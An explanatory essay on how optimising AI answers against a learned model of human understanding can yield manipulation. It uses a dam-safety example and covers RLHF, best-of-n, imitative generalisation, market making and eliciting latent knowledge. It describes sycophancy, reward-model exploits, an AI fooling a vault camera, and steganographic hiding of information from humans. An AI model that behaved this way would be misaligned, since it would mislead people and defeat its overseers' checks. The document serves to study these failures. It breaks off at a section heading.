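# How optimising answers against a learned model of human understanding can produce manipulation

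## What does it mean to optimise answers against a model of the reader?

People ask AI systems many questions whose answers they have no practical way to check. One response is to train a second model to predict what a person will believe after reading an answer, and then to favour the answers with the best-looking predictions. But a search thorough enough to find excellent explanations can also find explanations that only score as well, and some of those will persuade people of falsehoods.

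Suppose an AI system has ten years of readings from the pressure gauges inside an earth dam, along with inspection reports and rainfall records. Its analysis correctly shows that the dam is unsafe because seeping water is carrying soil out of the core. A regional official has to decide this week whether to drain the reservoir, which would leave the farmers below it without irrigation for a season. She is not an engineer, and the engineers she could call would need months to redo the analysis. The system writes several explanations, a second model predicts how well she will understand the situation after reading each one, and she receives the one with the highest predicted understanding.

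The question here is whether the dam is safe, and the explanations are the candidate answers. The official is the *reader*, the real person who reads an answer and forms beliefs from it (papers also call this person the listener, the judge or the user). The *reader model* is a learned model that predicts what she will believe, or how she will judge, after seeing an answer. It was trained on records of how people responded to other answers. It gives each candidate a *proxy score*, which stands in for the *true score*, meaning how much closer to the truth the answer leaves the official herself. Nobody can measure the true score on the spot. The *optimiser* is any procedure that raises the proxy score, which can be as simple as sorting a list. Several published proposals for getting accurate answers out of AI systems contain these parts under other names.

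### Why use a model instead of the person?

With one dam and four explanations, the official might be able to read each explanation and report what she made of it. This is harder when training an AI system, because training needs a judgement on every answer the system tries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the methods that shape current chat models, puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgement at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent.

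Training requires many scores. One common method filters a system's own answers and trains it on the best of them, and Lambert reports that successful versions generate 10 to 30 answers or more for each prompt. Thirty answers to each of 100,000 prompts would require three million scores. At a minute per answer, one person would need about 25 working years to score them all. Even an academic summarisation experiment, described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), used as many as 300,000 training samples.

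Another reason to use a model is that the official can read about the dam for the first time only once. By the third explanation, she already has opinions from the first two, whereas a model can be reset for each candidate explanation.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while machine-made judgements are consistent but biased. Replacing human judgements with machine-made ones is therefore a problem when optimising against them, because random noise tends to average out over many judgements, but a search can find and exploit a bias that recurs in every one.

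### How the optimiser works

The best-known way to optimise against predicted human judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applies it to summarising Reddit posts. People choose the better of two summaries of the same post. A model learns from many such choices to predict which summary a person would prefer. The summarising system then writes summaries, the model scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

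The model in the middle is a *reward model*, which is trained on human judgements and whose output serves as the reward in training. It is a limited reader model because it predicts a verdict on the answer. A fuller reader model would predict what the official now thinks about the dam.

*Best-of-n* is simpler. It draws n candidate answers, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The dam case above is an example with a small n. According to a statistical survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model. Lambert says the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques that use more computation to get a better answer.

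### What should the score reward?

So far the reader model has predicted that the official will "understand", but what counts as understanding is a choice. Suppose she is undecided at first, and the system has written three explanations.

- The gauge memo explains that pressure inside the dam has risen while the water level behind it has not, what this usually means, and how confident the analysis is. It is two dense pages, and the official will probably finish it worried but unsure.
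- The reassuring letter points out that the dam has stood for sixty years and passed every inspection. It is short, friendly and wrong.
- The photograph shows a long crack in the spillway, beside a picture of a town that another dam flooded. The crack is cosmetic and has nothing to do with the leak, but the official will come away certain that the dam is dangerous.

An *approval target* rewards answers that the reader is predicted to rate highly. Here the letter probably wins, since it is easy to read and brings welcome news. Reinforcement learning from human feedback ordinarily has an approval target, and it assumes that people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. The official can't recognise a good answer about dams. Lambert also warns that the preferred answer in a comparison is often only better than the other one, and both may be wrong. His example of the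 problems this can cause is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Data that weights supportiveness too heavily relative to accuracy can reinforce such replies.

A *movement target* rewards answers for changing the reader's predicted belief, whether or not the change is towards the truth. The letter and the photograph both score higher than the gauge memo on this target, although they push the official's belief in opposite directions. The target still has some appeal, because an explanation that doesn't change an undecided official's belief hasn't helped her much.

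In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk with language models that argued for an assigned political stance. They trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. With two open Llama models, this selection added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Both changes are modest, and the gain in persuasion was even smaller for models that had already been through a developer's own training. The direction of the changes still matters here, because the system selected replies for predicted opinion change without considering accuracy.

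An *accuracy target* rewards an answer when the reader's predicted belief matches a known correct answer. It correctly ranks the letter last, but it may not rank the gauge memo first. The score depends only on what the official ends up believing, not on how she got there, and the photograph leaves her more firmly convinced of the correct conclusion than the memo does.

The accuracy target also requires verified answers. The official's ministry has none for the dam, and if it did, it could send her the answer without the explanations. Answers are easier to verify in mathematics and programming, and Lambert describes a form of training in which the reward comes from checking the answer, with no reader involved. Elsewhere, a developer has to use old questions whose answers are now known, such as whether a particular dam failed or held, and hope that what the system learns carries over to open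 questions. That hope may be reasonable in some fields, but the questions on which people most need help from a more capable system are largely unsettled, so there are no verified answers to train on.

### Errors in the model and errors in the reader

An answer can get a high proxy score and still leave the official badly informed for either of two reasons, which are easy to confuse.

*Model error* is a difference between what the reader model predicts the reader will believe and what the reader would believe. Suppose that in the records behind the reader model, documents with numbered headings and a glossary usually left people well informed. The optimiser then finds an explanation that has headings, a glossary and almost no content. The model predicts that the official will understand it, but the official is baffled. Lambert mentions an extreme case from practice, in which systems learned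 to repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gave them high scores, although such text would not fool anyone who read it.

*Reader error* is a difference between what the reader would believe and what is true or supported by the evidence. In the example of the reassuring letter, the reader model correctly predicts that the official will finish the letter believing the dam is safe. Her belief is a reader error because the dam is still leaking.

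More data on how officials read would reveal the reader model's error about the empty document with the glossary. The letter would still top an approval ranking, because the model correctly predicts that readers will approve of it. Given an answer key, an accuracy target would rank the letter lower, but that target also depends on the reader model's predictions, so model error can still affect it. The two errors can also occur together, as when a model overestimates how well a confident tone informs people and people overestimate it too.

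### Goodhart's law

Among explanations that nobody has selected for their proxy scores, those with high predicted understanding may well be more helpful. Selecting for high scores causes trouble because of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once somebody optimises it. Lambert gives the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

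If the system writes four explanations, the one with the top score is probably just the clearest of the four. If it writes a hundred thousand, some will be very odd, and a few will happen to fit the blind spots of the reader model or the official. These may outscore the explanations that are really good. The 2026 survey likewise notes that in best-of-n, a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the model's errors. Optimising a proxy past the point where the true score begins to fall is called *overoptimisation*. How soon that point arrives depends on the size and distribution of the errors.

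Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. As Lambert explains, an overoptimised system has become better at raising the proxy score, but that score was the wrong thing to optimise.

### No intention to deceive

An optimiser can produce misleading answers without being designed to mislead. In the dam case, it compares the candidates' scores and returns the answer with the highest one. Even if every candidate were an honest attempt to explain the gauge readings, they would differ in phrasing and in what they left out, and selection would favour the omissions that happened to raise the score. Deliberate falsehood may not help much. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose, but it did not become significantly more persuasive.

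Some writers on AI manipulation allow for manipulation without intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate dimensions, so a system can have an incentive to influence people without planning to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) draws on a definition under which a system has intent if it reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect some objective, and uses it to distinguish purposeful from incidental manipulation. Sorting a list of honest drafts would count as incidental. A capable system might also plan to deceive the official, which would be an additional problem.

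*Manipulation* here means changing someone's beliefs by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning instead of giving them good evidence. Persuasion is broader and covers any change of belief brought about by communication, so the gauge memo persuades too. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, so whether the word fits this case depends on the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Claudia Mills's trickery account requires the manipulator to know that the reasons on offer are bad, which would mean that a sorting procedure cannot manipulate anyone. Michael Klenk's account fits far better, because his manipulator disregards whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the person influenced, though he too has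 in mind somebody with a mindset. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will capture the idea.

The argument about optimisation does not depend on a settled definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anne Barnhill's suggestion that, for many practical purposes, one can identify the specific feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. In the dam case, that feature is that an explanation succeeds through a weakness in the official's reasoning. The working definition leaves out some familiar kinds of manipulation, such as nagging, which is hardly possible in a single written explanation. It covers the photograph, even though the official reaches the right conclusion, but not the empty document with the glossary, which exploits a weakness in the reader model and merely confuses her.

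## Which methods for getting accurate answers rely on such a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model of people's judgements mainly because asking people is slow and expensive. Researchers have also proposed methods for questions that people could not judge well even with unlimited time and money, and these tend to contain a model of a person too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a general pattern in which other machine-learning systems help train or check a main system, and the scheme fails if the main system exploits their flaws. It subjectively rates that risk as high both for reinforcement learning on a reward model and for more elaborate schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. Imitative generalisation, market making and eliciting latent knowledge are related ideas that are still mostly theoretical,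 and each uses a predicted person differently.

### Imitative generalisation

Suppose a developer has two sets of dog photographs, one labelled by breed and one unlabelled. Every husky in the labelled set happens to stand on snow, but some in the unlabelled set stand on grass. A network trained on the labelled set could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a husky is any picture with many white pixels in the bottom half. Both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, so what the network does with a husky on grass depends on quirks of its training.

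Beth Barnes used this example in 2021 to explain imitative generalisation, which Paul Christiano proposed in *Learning the prior* (2020). A person finds the fluffy-dog rule far more plausible than the white-pixel rule even before seeing any photographs. Christiano wants this human sense of what is plausible, called a *prior*, to govern generalisation from old cases to new ones.

If both piles were small, the developer could hire someone to study the labelled photographs and then label the rest. If only the unlabelled pile were large, people could label a random sample of it, and a model could imitate them on the remainder. The difficult case is a labelled pile too large for anyone to study. Christiano proposes compressing its lessons into something a person can read, which he calls *z*. In the dog example, *z* is a set of written instructions for recognising breeds. The procedure runs as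 follows.

1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and a model learns to predict those judgements.
2. People look at a photograph alongside a text and judge how likely each label is if the text is true. Another model learns to predict these judgements.
3. A search looks for the text with the highest total score.
4. As the search moves on to new texts, people judge some of those as well, and the developer retrains both models.
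5. People receive the winning text and use it to label a sample of the unlabelled photographs. A final model imitates them on the rest.

The score in step 3 is

log prior(*z*) + the sum, over all labelled photographs, of log P(correct label | photograph, *z*),

where both terms are the models' predictions of what people would say. By Bayes' rule, and up to a constant, this is the log of the probability that a person would give to *z* after taking in all the labelled data. Say the fluffy-dog text has a log prior of −20 and the white-pixel text −45, and the labels contribute −10 under either. The totals are −30 and −55, so the fluffy-dog text wins and the person who reads it recognises the husky on grass.

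The readers here are the labellers, and the search optimises *z* against two models of them. The sum over photographs is an accuracy target, because it rises when the predicted human answer matches a known label. The prior is more like an approval target, because it is higher for text that people are predicted to find plausible.

Each kind of error can make the search choose a bad text. Suppose the first model gives some garbled text a log prior of −5, when any person would give it −60. If the text fits the labels as well as the others do, it scores −15 and wins because of a model error. Suppose instead that every husky in the labelled pile has blue eyes. A text that defines huskies by their blue eyes fits the labels, and plenty of people would find it plausible. If it wins, the models have predicted people correctly, but people will mislabel brown-eyed huskies, which is a reader error. The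 retraining in step 4 can catch the garbled text, because people will rate it badly, but it won't catch the one about blue eyes.

In the comments under Christiano's post, a user called ViktoriaMalyasova asked whether an image classifier made this way would still be open to *adversarial examples*, inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. Christiano replied that it would, because the method only distils an overseer's judgements into a network, as existing image classifiers already do. The question was about the final imitator, but the models that score *z* are also distilled from human judgements. They are probably more vulnerable, because the search tries text after text until something scores well, whereas the final imitator only labels the photographs it is given.

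In the same comments, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out another gap. A model could learn from *N* human answers, then answer ten times as many questions, and give a catastrophic answer so rarely that none turned up in training. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good average quality. He presented it as a way to reduce a harder problem, in which nobody knows which answers are good, to the ordinary problem of making a model robust.

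Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried that *z* might fill up with patterns that carry information without looking much like human writing. Christiano answered that *z* will stay readable, since its only purpose is to help a person make predictions. This is reassuring if the scores come from people, but if they come from models of people, a pattern that affects only the models can also raise the score.

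It is also unclear what *z* could be for a harder subject than dogs. For example, nobody knows how to write everything a network has learned about protein folding in a text that a person can use. Christiano first imagined *z* as something like a library, which people would consult with help from other models. In the comments he was less optimistic about compressing so much, and expected *z* to be about as large as the network itself.

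Barnes discusses a version in which *z* is a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do. These notes could be false and still fit the labelled photographs, as would a note describing the snow detector as a "husky detector". The hope is that a person would find this note implausible after seeing that the detector uses no information about ears, fur or tails. So the search would avoid false notes only where people can spot them and the model of their prior predicts that they will.

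### Market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) describes a method built around a reader model, called the predictor. In its simplest form, the method deals with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the dam is unsafe. The predictor forecasts the probability that the official will assign to "unsafe" at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, writes a text to move that forecast. The predictor revises its forecast in light of the text, the adversary writes again, and so on until the forecasts settle or the rounds run out. The official then reads everything the adversary has written and gives her own probability. Training pushes the predictor's forecasts towards her final probability and rewards the adversary in each round for how far the forecast moved.

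Suppose the predictor starts at 30%. The adversary produces the photograph of the cracked spillway, and the forecast jumps to 80%. The text that would now move the forecast most is an explanation that the crack is cosmetic, which brings it down to 35%. The gauge readings raise it to 85%, and if no further text can shift it, the process has converged. The developer then discards the adversary and uses the predictor to answer questions directly, so people who ask about the next dam don't have to read any of the adversary's texts.

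Hubinger uses prediction markets to argue that the forecast should settle somewhere useful. In a simple example, a "yes" share costs 40 cents and pays one dollar if an event happens, a "no" share costs 60 cents and pays one dollar if it doesn't, and a trader with 100 dollars can change the event's probability. If she can raise it to 70%, she buys 250 "yes" shares, which are then worth 175 dollars on average, and makes 75 dollars. If she can lower it to 10%, she buys about 167 "no" shares, which are then worth 150 dollars on average, and makes 50. Either way, she earns more the further she moves the probability from the price.

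A stable price in such a market suggests that no profitable manipulation is left and that the price already reflects everything traders could do. If the event is the official's final verdict and the manipulations are arguments, a stable forecast would be what she would believe after hearing every argument that could sway her. Hubinger calls this "a sort of reflective equilibrium".

The adversary has a movement target, like the reply-selection system in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but here a misleading text lets the next text earn a large reward by correcting it. The adversary also optimises against the predictor's forecast, and only indirectly against the official. A text that would not sway her still earns a reward if the predictor wrongly expects it to. Her final answer then shows that the forecast was wrong, and training adjusts the predictor.

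The scheme needs *myopic* agents, which care only about their reward in the current step. An adversary that planned ahead might release its information in tiny portions to collect more reward over many rounds. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind, and Christiano concluded that this was untenable for the same reason. A myopic adversary should put everything that pushes in its chosen direction into one text. The predictor must also be myopic, because its output can affect what the official believes, and a predictor that planned around this could make self-fulfilling forecasts. Hubinger thinks single-step myopia should be easier to verify than the whole-episode myopia that debate needs, and he counts this as a main advantage of his scheme.

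He also concedes that the process can settle on a falsehood, because the person may be "more convinced by false arguments than true arguments". He adds in the comments that this could happen even after she has heard every counterargument. In that case, a perfectly accurate predictor would report the reader's error as its answer. His partial remedy is cross-examination. The developer stores a copy of the adversary with each text, and later versions can question that copy or inspect its internal workings to expose a lie. This should help where a text contradicts what the adversary has computed, but it is less obviously useful against the photograph, which is a genuine picture of a real crack.

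Rohin Shah raised several objections in the comments, one of which is that market making can require the person to read much more than debate does. Suppose she needs the sum of 1,000 numbers and can only check the addition of two numbers at a time. In a debate, the two sides can keep narrowing their disagreement to half of the remaining list, and after about ten steps they reach an addition she can check. Market making would need a transcript about as long as the list, because she has no reason to trust the adversary's claim about half of it.

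Hubinger answered that the adversary could cite the predictor's forecasts for the two halves. If those are right, the person only has to add them, and the same reasoning applies to each half in turn, down to single numbers. Shah objected that this requires people to trust forecasts they cannot check. A predictor that outputs 2 + 5 = 8 could cite 8 − 5 = 2 as support, and then cite 2 + 5 = 8 to support 8 − 5 = 2. Arithmetic avoids this circularity because its cases have an obvious order from simpler to harder, but many questions have no such order.

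Shah also doubted that the forecasts would settle on the truth. To put numbers on his example, suppose there are 1,000 coins and 520 of them show heads. The adversary and the predictor see every coin. The person has to say how many heads there are, but sees only the coins that the adversary reveals, one per round for ten rounds. She counts the heads she has seen and assumes that half of the other coins are heads, which is sensible if the adversary picks coins at random.

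Her estimate starts at 500. She counts each hidden coin as half a head and each revealed coin as one or zero, so every reveal moves her estimate by half a head. The predictor's forecast of her final answer moves by nearly the same amount, because the predictor can't predict which coin will come next. The adversary therefore earns about 0.5 in every round. After ten rounds the person still says roughly 500, and a good predictor forecasts roughly 500, although it can see 520 heads. If the predictor instead forecast 520 from the start and never changed its forecast, the adversary would earn nothing, so the adversary has a reason to keep revealing random coins, which it can do without saying anything false.

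Hubinger replied that an adversary choosing this strategy would not be myopic in his sense, because it would be considering how its habits shape the predictor. Shah answered that random reveals earn more than nothing in each round, so even an adversary that looks only at the current round would prefer them. Hubinger accepted that ordinary training does not guarantee the stricter kind of myopia and that it is unknown whether his extra checks would. The coin example assumes a person with a fixed and rather naive rule, and Shah noted that a better rule would solve it. But people can't reasonably be expected to find the right rule for every question, especially questions they don't understand.

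Other commenters worried about questions that people take a very long time to settle. One asked how the predictor would have handled an educated person in 1690 considering whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Another pointed out that the adversary's first text might persuade the person of something and also persuade her to ignore every later text. This would be manipulation by any definition, and it would remove the corrections the scheme relies on.

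In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a version with language models. A model gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. Acting as a trader, the same model then wrote one sentence to move that probability as far as possible "without making up information". These steps repeated until there had been ten judgements or the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. The questions came from factual, commonsense and ethical benchmarks with known answers.

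The experiment tested whether a language model improves its answers when it argues with itself. No people took part, and no model predicted what a person would believe. Across the Qwen models, final answers were on average about 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than first answers, depending on the benchmark. The GPT and Llama models gained less, and both families lost about a point on questions of justice. Some of the gain may come from letting the model generate more reasoning. Gho and colleagues assumed good faith on both sides and did not study deceptive traders, so their results have little bearing on Hubinger's concession or Shah's objections.

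### The human simulator

In the proposals so far, the developer builds the reader model on purpose, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how one could appear by accident. Its example is an AI system that operates a vault with a diamond inside. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecast videos look good, a model learns to predict their judgements, and a search picks the actions whose videos the model scores highest.

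This method also optimises for human approval, but of videos instead of explanations. The search may find actions that keep the diamond safe, or that put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one. A person who watched the second video would approve of it, so a plan can succeed just because the viewer is mistaken.

The predictor must in some sense represent the theft, since it correctly forecasts what the camera will show after someone has tampered with it. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by training a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on situations that people understand well enough to label, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those.

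The *direct translator* answers by converting the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the forecast video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them. Their answers are identical when people can tell what happened, but if a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people make any mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

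A human simulator is an unintended reader model. It is trained for accuracy, with rewards for matching labels that people are confident about, and it may predict human beliefs without error. Given a video, it reports what a person would believe after watching it. Unlike the adversary in market making, it does not choose what she sees or try to change her mind.

When the search over actions uses this component's answers, actions that would lead a person to believe the diamond is safe get a good report, and the system is "back to incentivizing" tampering with the camera. Even a component that only describes beliefs can therefore help change them once something else optimises against its reports.

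Much of *Eliciting latent knowledge* is a contest between a builder, who proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker, who looks for any imaginable case in which that method fails. A counterexample shows that a failure is possible but is little evidence of how likely it is.

The first proposals are to find training cases that a human simulator would get wrong. People could operate the vault themselves, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. But a reporter that simulated a person who checks for every trick people know of would get all these cases right and still miss tricks that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more science to close the gap, but that might take far more computation than training the predictor did, so the predictor could still use facts that nobody has learned.

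The builder then suggests having "humans adopt the optimal Bayes net". A *Bayes net* is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, used to work out probabilities. Here it represents a person's whole picture of the world. The method is imitative generalisation, in which a model learns to predict what people would forecast if they changed their picture in some way, and a search finds the change that leads to the best forecasts. People with this improved picture could then operate the vault and label the results.

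The search optimises a change to someone's picture of the world for accuracy, using a model of how she would reason afterwards. But it measures accuracy by forecasts of the video, rather than by the labels that matter, which are about the diamond.

The breaker replies with an *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the basic concepts in two pictures of the world. The change that gives the best forecasts may discard familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". Someone who has learned to forecast the video by tracking the position of every atom might predict each frame correctly without knowing which atoms make up the diamond, and the score would not penalise this.

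Christiano and colleagues consider the atoms a convenient illustration, but worry more about messy mismatches involving things that people would not recognise as concepts at all. They also suggest that people who studied the new picture might eventually, perhaps suddenly, see how it corresponds to ordinary things. But they could not describe how anyone would recognise the right correspondence, and searching for a reporter that gives convincing answers could produce the human simulator again.

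### Thinking through a simulated person

Alex Turner suggested that the predictor could do part of its thinking inside a model of a person. The predictor works on the problem for a while, then an *encoder* writes its results into a fixed simulation of the person who labels the data. The simulated person thinks for some share of the available time, and a *decoder* carries the result back to the predictor. The reporter answers questions by reading the simulated person's beliefs. An encoder that filled those beliefs with a human simulator's guesses would waste the simulated person's thinking time, so the hope is that training favours an encoder that conveys the situation faithfully.

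Training rewards the encoder for accurate forecasts of the video and correct answers to the training questions, so the target is accuracy. It also optimises the encoder directly against a reader model, because it shapes what the simulated person believes. Turner assumes the simulation is perfect, which rules out model error.

A counterexample from Hubinger still breaks the scheme. The encoder could show the simulated person what several extra, imaginary cameras would record, which would be truthful and helpful on every training case. In a case where the imaginary cameras would also be fooled, the simulated person would wrongly conclude that the diamond is safe. Turner adds that distorting what the simulated person is told might make that person's thinking more useful to the predictor. He estimated a 90% chance that every simple design of this sort has a counterexample.

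In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the vault problem, held a competition for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one popular family of proposals, which rewards the reporter when its answers help another AI model with some task, most commonly guessing the predictor's internal state. An honest reporter would presumably be more useful than a human simulator, because its answers contain facts that the video does not show.

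The reward depends on what the other model can do with the answers, so this target differs from approval, movement and accuracy. The person matters only because the reporter still has to give the answers she would accept on the ordinary training questions.

The counterexample is hidden encoding, or *steganography*. A reporter could convey a lot of information to the other model through its choice of words and syntax, while a person would see only an ordinary answer about the diamond. Some entrants proposed removing such variation and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could still hide information in its answers about things the video leaves open, such as events on the far side of the moon. A developer could exclude questions about the moon, but the video often leaves a person just as unable to tell whether someone has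 tampered with the camera, so a reporter could hide information in that answer too. The organisation considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this, and awarded prizes to proposals that only this version of the counterexample defeated.

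## How does selection turn errors in the model into persuasive wrong answers?

Imitative generalisation, market making and the vault all involve a search for outputs that score well with an imperfect model of a person. The failures described so far are specific, such as garbled text or a staged video, but there is also a general statistical reason to expect them. It explains why a small search can be useful while a larger one with the same reader model does harm.

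### High scores contain more error

Any proxy score can be split in two:

proxy score = true score + error.

This is only a definition of the error, so it holds for every reader model as long as both scores use the same scale. The error can be split again by imagining a perfect reader model, one that always predicts the reader correctly:

error = (proxy score − perfect model's score) + (perfect model's score − true score).

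The first bracket comes from model error and is large for the empty document with the glossary. The second comes from reader error and is large for the reassuring letter when the target is approval or movement. A perfect model of the reader would remove only the first.

The optimiser ranks explanations by the total of their true score and the reader model's error. It therefore ranks an explanation with a true score of 1 and an error of 3 above one with a true score of 3 and no error. When it chooses from many explanations, the one it picks is probably overrated, even if the reader model doesn't overrate explanations on average.

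Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved a version of this for business decisions. If three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 0.85. Whoever picks that project should expect to be disappointed by that much. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post by lukeprog, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty projects. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

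The optimiser's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures, the expected disappointment with three projects falls to 0.54 when neighbouring true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. An AI system's drafts of an answer to the same question may well be close in quality, so error has more influence on which draft is chosen.

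An example with invented numbers shows how much of a high score to believe. In this example, the true scores and errors of candidate explanations are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an average explanation has a true score of 0. The proxy score is the true score plus the error, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of n standard normals averages about (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. For n = 1,000 this is 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts has a mean proxy score of 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. True score and error have equal variance, so on average each makes up half of any given proxy score, and the winning draft's mean true score is about 2.3. Half the apparent gain is error, but the official still gets a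 much better explanation than an average draft.

More generally, the share of a proxy score that is real is

variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, this share would be one fifth. The winner's proxy score would rise to about 7.2, while its true score would fall to about 1.4. Optimising against a worse reader model can therefore produce higher proxy scores.

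Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge, which here means halving every proxy score. This corrects the expectation but doesn't change the ranking, which would change only if some scores were less reliable than others. A commenter under lukeprog's post gave the example of nine boxes that each hold 45 gold coins and have very unreliable labels, one of which happens to read 60. A tenth box has a label that reads 50 and is accurate to within a coin. Someone who trusts all the labels equally will choose the box labelled 60 and get only 45 coins.

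### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse is the mildest of several ways in which a proxy can fail. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms, and explanations of the dam could fail through any of them.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the effect just calculated. When two drafts are equally clear and the reader model happens to overrate one, that one wins. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post on which the paper builds, Garrabrant points out that if this is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about this effect. The objection is reasonable, since regression makes optimisation less rewarding than it looks but doesn't make it harmful.

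*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation reaches answers unlike those used to learn how the proxy relates to the goal. For example, a reader model's training records might cover explanations of two to twenty pages, with the shorter ones leaving people better informed. A search might then find a single line reading "Some seepage is normal in earth dams." *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the extremal form to extrapolation and the regressional form to interpolation. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply once the search leaves the familiar range.

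*Causal Goodhart* arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated for a reason that the optimiser's changes don't affect. For example, careful engineers may write longer reports and also inform people better, but training a system to write longer reports doesn't make it more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses answer length as its example. Garrabrant notes that the causal form disappears if one only chooses among existing options, so it is more of a danger in training than in sorting finished drafts.

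*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with its own goals. A water company that wants the reservoir kept full might learn how the ministry scores explanations, then submit high-scoring drafts that conclude the dam is safe. An AI system with its own aims could do the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models it tested as too weak for this to be likely, and warns against extending its results to models that could do it. The argument below does not depend on there being an adversary.

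### A rare exploit

The result of the illustration changes if 1 candidate in 500 is an *exploit*, an extremal failure with a true score of −2 and an error of +10. Its proxy score is 8, which an ordinary candidate reaches less than once in 100 million draws, so an exploit wins whenever the pool contains one.

The chance that n draws include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. For n = 100 this is 18%. In the other 82% of searches the winner is an ordinary candidate, and the earlier method gives it a mean true score of 1.77 and a mean proxy score of 3.55. The overall averages are

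mean true score = 0.82 × 1.77 + 0.18 × (−2) ≈ 1.1

mean proxy score = 0.82 × 3.55 + 0.18 × 8 ≈ 4.4.

The same calculation for other values of n gives:

| Candidates drawn | Chance of an exploit | Mean true score if there were no exploits | Mean true score | Mean proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 6% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 18% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 2.3 | −1.4 | 7.5 |

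The mean true score peaks at around 40 draws. By about 350 draws the search does no better than picking a draft at random, and after that it does worse. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement throughout.

A larger search raises the chance of drawing an exploit much faster than it improves ordinary winners. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the highest of n standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln n), which grows very slowly. The chance of drawing an exploit at first grows almost in proportion to n. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises an ordinary winner's true score by about 0.7 and makes an exploit about nine times as likely.

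Ordinary tests of the reader model would hardly reveal the problem. One common test checks whether the model gives the better of two random answers the higher score. The model in the illustration passes 75% of the time without exploits and 74.7% of the time with them.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whether or Where?* why such averages are uninformative. When the highest-scoring of 64 answers is selected, it comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, but those scores make up very little of an average over random answers. They also prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n, the number of answers drawn, approaches 1/δ. For exploits that make up 1 candidate in 500, this is about 500 draws.

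### Why the winning errors tend to persuade

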